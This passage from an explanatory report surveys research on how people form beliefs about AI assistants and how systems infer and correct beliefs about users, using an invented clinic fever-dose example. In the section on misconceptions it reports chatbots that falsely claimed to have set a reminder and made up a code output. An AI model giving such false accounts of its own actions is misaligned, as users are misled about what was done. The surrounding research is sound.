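A stored note may repeat what a user said, but a system can also infer things the user never stated. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Each person rated about 12 inferences. They picked half themselves, and the researchers' program picked the other half, which it had scored as the most sensitive.

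People were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise made a large difference:

| Participants' view of the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

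A panel that showed inferences as the system made them might therefore cause less unease than a long list that a user discovers a year later. The study showed people the inferences about them only once, so it couldn't test this.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered wrong and 15 they considered right, so accuracy alone didn't make an inference welcome. A "correct this" button wouldn't help with the accurate ones. Monteiro and colleagues recommend three controls: correction for false inferences, restriction for true ones that the user wants to keep private, and expiry for those that mattered only briefly. One participant complained, "I only asked you one time," about the system treating a single request as a habit.

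Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools used it to take actions for the user.

These results probably understate how uneasy the public would be, because the participants knew a lot about AI and were willing to upload their chat histories for a study. The inferences came from the researchers' own program, so they show what a company could work out, which may differ from what ChatGPT had worked out.

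### What to put on the panel

The main argument against showing people these estimates is that some will find them upsetting, especially when the estimates are wrong. A panel can also reveal private information to anyone who shares the device. But hiding an estimate doesn't stop it from affecting the advice. Without the panel, the system would still have offered dresses to the man in the TalkTuner study, and he would have had less idea why.

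A reasonable compromise is to show only the facts that could change the current answer and keep the rest on a separate page. For the fever question, these are the patient's age, weight and any other medicines, each marked "not given" until the parent supplies it. The parent's gender, education and income do not affect the dose, so the clinic has no reason to display or estimate them.

These facts should also expire. Suppose the parent asked about their own headache last week and the assistant stored "patient: adult". The assistant would then assume the wrong age when the parent asks about the child's fever tonight. It should keep the patient's age only for the current conversation, unless it stores the information under the child's name. If it does, it should store a date of birth instead of an age, and ask for the weight again after a few months.

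### How a correction can fail to reach the answer

Suppose the parent first types that the child weighs 30 kilograms, then finds the scales and changes this to 20. If the assistant goes on using 30, the dose will still be too high. Whether the correction works depends partly on what it changes:

| What the user corrects | What changes | Why the answer may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stored note | Text that the system can consult later | Other chats, replies or summaries still contain the old fact |
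| A displayed label | The words on the screen | The model may still use the old value when it writes |
| An internal belief | The activations that shape the answer | Later remarks can shift it back, and other beliefs may move with it |

#### Old facts in other places

Deleting a message often leaves its information elsewhere in the conversation. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user deletes the two messages that gave their location, but a reader could still work it out from later messages. In the fever case, the parent might delete "30 kilograms", but the assistant's reply with a dose for that weight would still be in the conversation.

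An update can also remove too much. In one test in *PACMI* (2026), a language model that rewrote its own notes replaced Berlin with Singapore as a user's home city, and could then no longer identify where the user had lived before. An assistant should overwrite a child's recorded weight if it was wrong from the start, but keep the old weight with its date if the child has grown.

#### The right label and the wrong answer

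A model can also register a correction and then not use it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models several successive values for the same fact and asked for the latest one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, failed a simple version of this test 333 times, giving an earlier value in 331 of those cases.

The researchers then used a probe on conversations in which the model had given an outdated answer about a user's preferences. The probe assigned an average probability of 84.8 per cent to the current value. A panel driven by that probe would have shown the parent the current weight, "20 kilograms", while the assistant calculated the dose for the old weight of 30. Guo and colleagues traced the error to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Several old values together could receive more attention than the new one. Redirecting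 attention to the current value fixed most of the errors without retraining.

Repeating the old value can make the problem worse, even with a clear statement that it is out of date. When the researchers moved such a statement closer to the question, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in the same test. With a small model, developers should therefore avoid adding a line such as "weight changed from 30 to 20 kilograms" to the text the model reads. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes a chat interface in which users can correct the earlier message itself.

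More capable models handle simple corrections well. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly in a version with 256 old values. But when models had to work out the current state from a log of 2,048 linked operations, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in only 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both were right in all 40 when given the current state directly. Keeping track of a single change of weight is much easier than following such a log, but it is still safer to give the model a short list of current facts than to have it reconstruct them from months of conversation.

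#### Beliefs that drift back

A stereotype can also override what users tell a model about themselves. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on scripted conversations. In one, a user said he was a man and then talked about clothing design, and the model came to treat him as a woman. All three models made this kind of mistake about gender.

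Steering the activations towards the user's stated identity countered the effect. A control like TalkTuner's arrows may therefore be more durable than a typed correction, at least in small models. However, steering one attribute often changed others in the Belief Self-Distillation experiments.

### Latent Mirror, a proposal to trace advice to its cause

TalkTuner showed what the chatbot had inferred but not which remarks had led to the inference. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an application, Latent Mirror, that would show both. In its example, a user asks why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks. Latent Mirror searches the user's history and the model's activations and suggests that the model inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once. The user can then suppress that inference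 and see whether the recipes change.

The last step matters most, because the suggested cause might be wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that methods for translating activations into words can produce descriptions that the model's computation doesn't support. Nobody has built Latent Mirror, and it would need months of personal data. A company could use the resulting profile for advertising, one of the uses that made participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study uncomfortable.

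### Testing corrections in the fever case

The clinic can run the same kind of comparison without access to the model's activations. In an invented example, its developers write 200 test conversations in which the parent changes the patient from an adult to a six-year-old. The panel updates every time, but in six conversations the assistant still gives the adult dose. On the earlier scale, where an overdose counts as a loss of 100, this 3 per cent failure rate adds an expected loss of 3 to each correction, which is more than the loss from asking a question. The developers should also change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the parent's education, and check that the dose stays the same.

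In a safer design, the language model doesn't calculate the dose. The parent confirms the age and weight in the panel, and an ordinary program calculates the dose from those two fields, so an old value elsewhere in the conversation can't affect it. If the assistant has already given an adult dose, it also has to tell the parent not to give that dose, because the parent may already have gone to measure out the medicine.

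## How users form beliefs about a system, and where those beliefs go wrong

A parent who corrects their child's age in a panel may still believe that the assistant has the child's medical record. In their next question, they may leave out an allergy, as they left out the age, because they assume the assistant already has that information. To prevent this, the clinic has to know where the belief comes from.

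A functional mental model covers what people can do with a system and how to use it, and a structural one also covers how the system works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, take the distinction from earlier research on a music recommender, whose users were more satisfied after learning how it worked. In the fever case, a user can be right in the functional belief "I can ask this for a dose" but wrong in the structural belief "it looks up my child's record before it answers."

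People don't always need a structural model of a system to rely on it. Few of us could explain how a calculator works, but *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people rely on calculators without hesitation because they behave as expected.

### Where the beliefs come from

Structural beliefs often come from other software. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites research showing that users confuse generating an answer with searching for one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) describes a study in which users expected an AI assistant to follow fixed rules or look things up in a database. The parent's mistake is similar. If the clinic's app already shows their appointments and prescriptions, they will naturally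 assume the assistant can see them too.

Human-like language encourages functional beliefs, because people expect a fluent speaker to have the abilities that usually go with fluency. For example, a pharmacist who can explain paracetamol clearly will also think to ask who it is for. Language also affects structural beliefs. According to research cited in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), people with a computing background tend to treat a nonsensical reply as an error, while novices may see it as the model's choice.

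Early successes and failures also shape functional beliefs, and failures can weigh heavily. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated an AI that had to spot anyone near a railway track. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see.

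There is less evidence about marketing. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that strong benchmark results may lead people to expect success on untested tasks, but offers this as a plausible example, not a finding. Slogans can also lead people to underestimate a system. Lin argues that phrases such as "just autocomplete" describe how developers train a model but lead people to overlook what a finished product can do with search and other tools.

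Finally, a system can make false statements about itself. One user in O'Brien and colleagues' data asked a chatbot for a reminder to call someone in two days. It replied that it had set one for 2pm, although it could not set reminders. The user might not find out until they missed the call.

### Understanding the system did not improve oversight

People who know how a system works seem likely to catch more of its mistakes. Rismani and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely. Their own study, published in April 2026, tested the idea on an AI writing assistant.

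The 48 participants knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the one in the study, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, for example that a language model generates suggestions and the program then filters them. Everyone had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. When participants asked for help, the assistant offered up to five suggestions for continuing the text. The researchers had added a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions.

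| | Functional video | Structural video |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about how it worked answered correctly (out of 3) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained an added mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The group with the structural video understood the system better but accepted more flawed suggestions per word, and their finished letters contained significantly more errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions or how much they edited them. Both groups picked flawed suggestions less often than the 40 per cent expected from random choice, so they were avoiding mistakes to some extent.

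The study provides no evidence that a structural explanation improves oversight, and only weak evidence that it makes oversight worse. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the groups did not differ significantly in the share that contained mistakes. Sixteen of the 24 people in the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 10 in the structural group. When the researchers accounted for native language, the difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). In their pilot with eight people, by contrast, the functional group did worse, with mistakes in 22 per cent of the suggestions it accepted, compared with 11 per cent for the structural group.

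Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and so led people to trust it too much. Participants may also have cared more about finishing quickly than about polishing the letter. Or the video may have taught the wrong thing for this purpose, since it explained where suggestions came from but not when they were likely to be wrong. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*, an earlier study of a word game, found that players who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities. It concluded that people need to analyse a system's behaviour as well as understand its technology. For the parent, "this assistant can't see medical records" would be far more useful than an explanation of how language models predict words.

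### Misplaced expectations in programming conversations

O'Brien and colleagues looked for false beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without tools. It couldn't open web pages, run programs, produce images or remember earlier conversations, so a request that assumed it could may have reflected a misconception.

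The researchers first had to find misconceptions that different people could recognise consistently. In an early attempt, agreement between annotators was only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One problem was that when a user asks whether a program "works", it is unclear whether they expect the chatbot to run it. The researchers dropped such cases and kept eight misconceptions with clear examples. After three annotators discussed their disagreements and clarified a rule, their agreement reached 0.72.

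Researchers used language models to search 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python for likely misconceptions, and people checked the results. After the researchers removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, of which 450 (60 per cent) contained at least one possible misconception. The rate is this high only because the search had picked out suspicious conversations. In an earlier random sample of 500, the researchers flagged 50 (10 per cent).

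Four misconceptions accounted for nearly all the cases:

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | With an explicit refusal | Users who did it again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can read web pages | 221 | 25% | 18% |
| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 | 26% | 9% |
| It can run code | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| It can produce images, plots or sound | 62 | 63% | 0% |

The other four were that the chatbot remembered earlier conversations (8), could access the user's computer (7), knew about the latest software versions (6) or would obey a command such as "clear" (5).

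#### How the chatbot responded

Only 31 per cent of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal, such as a statement that the chatbot could not browse the internet. Sometimes the chatbot answered with a caveat. For example, it wrote a program to extract data from a page it had never seen and warned that the details might need changing. It also did a different task from the one requested, such as giving a Python program to someone who wanted a number.

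Other replies were more misleading. When one user asked for the result of some code, the chatbot replied "Sure!" and made up an output. It also attempted calculations without mentioning any limitation. For an apparent homework question, it calculated the Earth's temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, close to absolute zero, and the user went on to the next problem.

Judging by the table, people seem to learn from failures they can see. No user asked for a picture in a second conversation, which a text-only chatbot can't easily fake, but people kept asking it to read web pages, which it can easily pretend to have done. However, users who met a clear refusal may have stopped using the chatbot and so dropped out of the data. The researchers also identified users by internet address, which several people can share, and counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses some.

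#### Why a prompt is only indirect evidence

A prompt shows what someone asked for, but not necessarily why they asked. Some users were probably testing the chatbot. Others may have pasted in a whole homework assignment, including an instruction to attach a screenshot, without expecting the chatbot to do every part. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call these *potential* misconceptions.

Whether a belief is false also depends on the product and the date. OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a tool for running Python in 2023 and later made it a default feature, so asking ChatGPT to run code could be a mistake in one version and sensible in another. Many current assistants can also search the web. The counts therefore don't reliably show which false beliefs are most common now, but they do show how easily people can misjudge what a chat box can do when it looks the same whatever is connected to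 it.

A false belief may also never appear in the logs. The parent's question, for example, doesn't mention the medical record. The clinic would need to ask parents what information they think the assistant has, or use one of the other methods for estimating beliefs.

### Learning where an AI makes mistakes

A user who knows exactly what a system can do still has to judge when to accept its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn to do this. Participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin said whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the object checked, with no gain or loss.

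Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who always accepted its answers would gain nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A player who learned when Marvin was wrong and accepted only its correct answers would average 3.2 cents a round (0.8 × 4).

In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. A player first learned to reject Marvin's answers about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. Players did worse when the errors followed a more complicated rule or the objects had more features. They also struggled when errors were partly random. When Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the others, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half, even with practice.

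A language model's errors may be even harder to learn than Marvin's, because Marvin was far simpler. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in wording, length or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one. It argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if people can't tell where it is reliable.

### When an update breaks what users have learned

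Accurate beliefs about a system can become false when developers change it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues used the same game but updated Marvin halfway through, raising its accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Players did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it introduced errors where Marvin had been reliable, they did worse than players whose Marvin was not updated.

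The payments show how this can happen. Suppose a player has learned the old errors perfectly and earns 3.2 cents a round. After the update, Marvin is right about everything it used to get wrong, but it now makes errors in 15 per cent of rounds, all of them cases the player has learned to accept. Until the player notices, they will earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round, even though Marvin has become more accurate.

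Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They retrained simple models on more data for three tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital. The new versions performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version was wrong in 60 per cent of the cases where the old one had been right. Penalising new errors during training improved compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

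Changing what a system can access may matter as much as changing its accuracy. If the clinic connected its assistant to medical records, the parent's belief would become true, and parents who still typed in the child's age would lose only a few seconds. Disconnecting the records later would be much more dangerous, because parents would have learned from experience that they could leave details out.

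### Generalising from a few answers

Most people guess how a system will do on other questions after seeing a few of its answers, not after 75 rounds of practice with immediate feedback. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Each respondent estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

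For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict. Its predictions suggested that people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

The researchers then used BERT's predictions to estimate how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong. It had the worst score for a cautious user who wanted to be 99 per cent sure, but only narrowly, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model. No one in the study was making real decisions. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its particular mistakes are weak evidence about today's models.

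#### Why a better model can do more harm

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to illustrate the problem. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. The second model is more capable, but someone who sees it solve advanced calculus problems may reasonably trust it with basic calculus too. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who asks the first model only about arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

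The same can happen with medical advice. In an invented example, an old assistant gives a wrong dose in 10 of every 1,000 answers, but its mistakes are so obvious that parents catch nine of them. A new version makes only four mistakes in 1,000 answers, but they look plausible and parents catch just one. The number of wrong doses that reach a child rises from one to three. Cutting errors from 10 to four makes children safer only if the share parents miss rises by less than two and a half times.

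#### Do people expect AI to find the same things hard?

Later research has examined why people guess wrong. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge an AI by what humans find difficult. They treat a failure on an easy task, or a success on a hard one, as strong evidence about its overall ability, and may reject a useful system as a result. The paper's abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), also describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Unhelpful answers reduced trust and engagement more when they were less like what a person would have said, although they were no less informative than other unhelpful answers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly found that people tend to project themselves onto an AI.

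But a newer experiment found that the amount people would pay to use an AI tool depended little on which tasks it failed. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool for a chance to win 50 cents. Their average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the tool failed on the simplest diagrams and 25 when it failed on the most complex, but this difference was not significant.

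Anthis and colleagues suggest that surprising errors matter less when their pattern is easy to see. In their experiment, "it fails on simple diagrams" was about as easy to learn as "it fails on complex ones". The pattern is rarely this clear in real systems, so the result doesn't rule out the problem that Vafa and colleagues described.

The bids also suggest that people adjusted too little. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 27 cents if they expected a 54 per cent chance of success, and 21 cents if they expected 42 per cent. The tool's actual success rate had fallen much further, from 90 to 50 per cent. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked gambling. This could explain why the bids were low, but less easily why they fell so little.

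### Common false beliefs

Users are especially confused about memory, partly because "memory" can mean several things. Lin distinguishes what a model learned in training, what is in the current conversation, and what the product stores separately. A chatbot may have all three or only the first two. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one person said "I don't know how it works" and another was unsure whether their chatbot had a memory at all.

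Users may also expect a system to recognize its own limits. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports a study in which even GPT-5 could not reliably predict which tasks it would fail. Some newer models did better on ConfidenceBench, but when a user asks "are you sure?", the answer still comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

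| False belief | Why the parent might hold it | Decision it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| It can see my child's record | The assistant is in the clinic's app | Whether to type the child's age, weight and other medicines |
| It remembers what I told it | They mentioned an allergy last month | Whether to mention the allergy again |
| It has live data | It answers like a search engine | Whether to check for a recent recall of the medicine |
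| It knows when it is wrong | It sounds sure and says so when asked | Whether to check the dose with a pharmacist |

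## Estimating what a user believes about the system

A user who leaves a fact out of a question may think the assistant already has it, or may not have thought to mention it. To tell which, the assistant has to estimate what that user believes about it. Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs theory of mind. Second-order theory of mind is an agent's model of what another party believes about the agent's own beliefs. *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2022) describes it as "I can think about what you think about my mind". In the fever case, "the patient is probably an adult" is a situation estimate, and "the parent probably thinks I know the patient's age" is a second-order estimate.

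Developers can get such an estimate in four main ways, listed here from the most intrusive to the least:

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What users report about their trust or beliefs | What they do, and beliefs they have never put into words |
| Prediction task | What users expect the system to do in a given case | The reasons for the expectation |
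| Inference from behaviour | Beliefs that would explain users' choices | Other beliefs that would explain the same choices |
| Inference from dialogue | Beliefs that show in users' wording | Beliefs that users never express |

### Questionnaires

Researchers studying trust in AI most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed for automation in 2000. Seven of its 12 statements express trust and five express distrust. Its developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because people who agreed with one kind of statement tended to disagree with the other.

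In a preregistered experiment, Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems operate and then rate them. A single scale from distrust to trust fitted the ratings poorly. The fit became acceptable only when trust and distrust were treated as separate.

Combining trust and distrust items into one score can hide important differences. Suppose that answers run from 1 to 7 and the researcher reverses the distrust items before averaging. Someone who answers 4 throughout gets the same score, 4, as someone who averages 6 on the trust items and 6.8 on the distrust items, although the first person is indifferent and the second feels both strong trust and strong distrust. A parent who trusted the assistant's knowledge of medicines but distrusted its knowledge of the patient might answer like the second person.

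Even a sound measure of trust may not predict what people do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

A trust score also doesn't show what the trust is based on. A parent could give the assistant the highest score because it explains things clearly or because they think it has their child's record. The clinic would learn more by asking, "Can this assistant see your medical record?" Scharowski and colleagues caution that single questions are generally poor measures of complex constructs such as trust, but access to a record is a simple fact, so one question should be enough.

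The main drawback of the survey is that a question can change what a user believes. A parent may realise only on reading it that the assistant might not have the record. That helps the parent, but the survey will then underestimate how many other users hold the false belief. The clinic should also repeat the survey from time to time. *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, a study of an online course, found significant changes over time in how humanlike and intelligent students thought a virtual teaching assistant was.

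### Asking users to predict what the system will do

A user's prediction of what a system will do can reveal a belief the user has never put into words, and developers can check the prediction against the system's behavior. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) used a prediction question to make sure that participants understood a virtual robot. After reading a description and playing a practice round, participants saw a position in a game and predicted which way the robot would move next. Those who answered incorrectly returned to the description and repeated the question until they got it right.

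The clinic could ask, "If you request a dose without giving an age, what will the assistant do?" and offer three answers: look the age up, assume an adult, or ask. A parent who chose the first would reveal the false belief that the assistant can look up the age, without having to think about medical records.

A correct prediction doesn't establish that a user's belief is correct, because different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. A parent might expect the assistant to ask for a child's age because it has no record of the child, or because it double-checks the record it has. A parent who wrongly believes the assistant has a record could still leave out an allergy. Asking for a second prediction, about allergies, would help to distinguish the two beliefs, but few people with a sick child will answer a series of test questions. Prediction tasks therefore suit testing before launch better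 than everyday use.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Using behaviour requires no extra effort from the user, because the system only has to record what they do. In the main part of Brooks and Szafir's study, 102 people moved a character across a grid, past the virtual robot, to reach a goal. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased the character. The researchers knew what each participant believed because they had told them which of these the robot would do.

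Their program assumed that people usually choose the moves that would work best if the robot behaved as they expect. It then used Bayes' rule to infer people's beliefs about the robot from their moves. For the 92 people held out for testing, it identified the right belief 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and ranked the right belief in its top two 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

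Most errors came from confusing beliefs that lead to the same behaviour. People can safely pass close to a robot that stands still or heads for a known place, and they keep away from one that chases them or moves at random. Their moves therefore revealed whether they thought the robot was safe to approach, but gave much less information about why they thought so.

#### Trust as a hidden state

Robotics researchers have mostly tried to infer something simpler, a single level of trust. They treat trust as a hidden state, which the robot can't observe but which affects what it does observe. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes an early model, OPTIMo, that estimated trust from the robot's performance, people's interventions and their own reports of trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) inferred trust from the robot's record of successes and failures,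 without repeated questionnaires.

In that second model, expected trust is the share of good experiences in a weighted count of good and bad ones. To use invented figures, someone with 8 points of good experience and 2 of bad has an expected trust of 8/10, or 0.8. If a success adds one point and a failure adds two, a success would raise trust to 9/11, or 0.82, and a failure would lower it to 8/12, or 0.67. The model can therefore reproduce the finding that failures affect people's trust more than successes do. Once it has its weights for a person, though, it updates the estimate only from the robot's successes and failures, not from what the person does.

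Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, also estimated trust from each person's actions. Their robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reached for something, the person could let it continue or step in and pick up the object themselves. The robot kept a probability for each of seven levels of trust. It raised the probability of the higher levels when the person let it take the glass, and of the lower levels when they stepped in.

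The researchers compared this robot with one that ignored trust and went for the glass first. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles, which nobody would have minded it dropping, and left the glass until last. People stepped in to save the glass less often with the trust-aware robot, by 31 per cent in an online experiment with 201 participants and by 71 per cent in a laboratory experiment with 20. The robot never dropped anything in either experiment, so these interventions were unnecessary.

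Reported trust, however, did not differ significantly on average between the two robots, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behavior. But the experiments don't show how much the estimate of trust contributed, because they didn't include a robot that always began with the bottles, which might have done just as well.

#### Combining conduct and self-report

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot for legal, financial and hiring questions that estimates users' trust from whether they accept its answers and from their own ratings of it. The starting weights are 0.7 for behavior and 0.3 for ratings. The program then squares the weights and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.845 and 0.155, so behavior counts more than five times as much as ratings.

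That is a questionable choice for a health assistant. Parents sometimes follow advice they don't trust because they have no alternative, and the program would record this as trust. A designer could instead keep the two figures separate and investigate further when they differ a lot.

A single trust level also can't represent the belief that matters most in the fever case. It might predict whether the parent will follow the advice, but not which facts the parent will leave out.

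### Inferring beliefs from dialogue

In a conversation, most of the evidence of what a user believes about the system is in the user's words. Wang and Goel describe a ten-week trial of a virtual teaching assistant in a course with about 376 students. Every two weeks, students rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable the assistant was, and the researchers compared these ratings with the students' questions. Wordier questions were associated with lower ratings. Questions that were easier to read, more positive, more varied and better adapted to the assistant's replies were associated with higher ratings.

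Those regressions predicted the views of the student community, which is much easier than predicting one student's views. They also predicted general impressions of the assistant. A student who found it highly intelligent could be right or wrong about which course documents it could search.

A newer measure works on single messages. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to label messages in which a user treats an assistant as having thoughts or feelings, such as "What do you think?" In simulated conversations, about 34 per cent of user messages did so. On a set of 30 messages, the program's labels agreed fairly well with those of two trained people, but it found only four of the six messages that both people had marked.

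Language models simulated the users in this study, and the results depended heavily on which model was used. Giving the simulated user an anxious need for closeness raised the share of such messages by 2 to 24 percentage points. Real people may also write "What do you think?" out of habit. The clinic could train a similar program to label messages in which users seem to assume that the assistant has information it lacks, but it would need messages from real people who had also said what they believed.

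Developers can also have a language model keep notes on the user's beliefs. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, built an agent that records its estimates of the other speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. After each turn, it can add, revise or withdraw an estimate, but only if it is confident enough in the change. With one small model, the full system, which also adapts to cultural cues, raised the average score for simulated social conversations from 3.56 to 3.80, though this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

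Such notes may be of limited use. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites research by Ni and colleagues in which models could identify a speaker's mental states, including trust, but couldn't use them to predict how the conversation would continue. The standard for judging such inferences can also be a problem. *DialToM* (2026), which tests them, includes a scoring guide that compares a model's reading of a speaker with a human reader's, but the two could agree and both be wrong about what the speaker believed.

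### A worked update

An assistant could use Bayes' rule to combine several weak clues. Suppose an adult with a fever asks a clinic's assistant how much paracetamol to take. They already take other medicines but don't name them. The clinic needs to know whether the user thinks the assistant can see their record, because some other medicines also contain paracetamol. The figures in this example are invented.

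1. **Starting point.** A survey of the app's users suggests that 30 per cent think the assistant can see their record, so the prior probability is 0.3.
2. **The user leaves out their current medicines.** People who think the assistant has their record do this 90 per cent of the time, and other people do it 40 per cent of the time.

   P(thinks so | omission) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49

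3. **The user then asks whether they can take it "with my usual tablets".** The chance of this phrase is 0.5 for people who think the assistant has their record and 0.1 for other people.

   P(thinks so | both clues) = (0.49 × 0.5) / (0.49 × 0.5 + 0.51 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83

The phrase "my usual tablets" is stronger evidence of the false belief than the failure to list medicines. People with the false belief are five times as likely as those without it to use the phrase, but only 2.25 times as likely to leave out their medicines. Many people forget to list their medicines, but few would use that phrase with someone who can't know which tablets they mean.

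The result depends on the assumed share of users who hold the false belief. If developers put it at 5 per cent, the same two clues would give a probability of only 0.37. The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent, but someone who writes "my usual tablets" has, in a sense, left out their medicines a second time. If, given the omission, the phrase were only twice as likely from people with the false belief as from others, the final probability would be 0.66.

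The clinic can replace the invented figures by asking a sample of users, just after they send a question, whether they think the assistant can see their record. It can then count how often those who said yes and those who said no left out their medicines or used phrases like this one. A second sample would show whether the estimates are calibrated.

### An agent that models what its teacher thinks it knows

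The worked update only estimates what the user believes about the system. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built an agent that also acts on such an estimate, and tested it with people. An earlier paper, *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025), argued that confusing feedback from a learner makes teaching harder by giving the teacher false beliefs about what the learner knows.

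#### The card-sorting task

A person teaches the agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Each card has four features (colour, fill, number and shape), and each feature has three possible values. A rule uses only one feature. For example, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either. There are 24 possible rules, because each of the four features allows six ways of assigning one value to bin 1 and another to bin 2.

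The teacher places a card, and the agent makes a statement about what it has learned. They repeat this until the teacher thinks the agent is certain of the rule and tries to end the session. If the agent isn't certain, the session continues.

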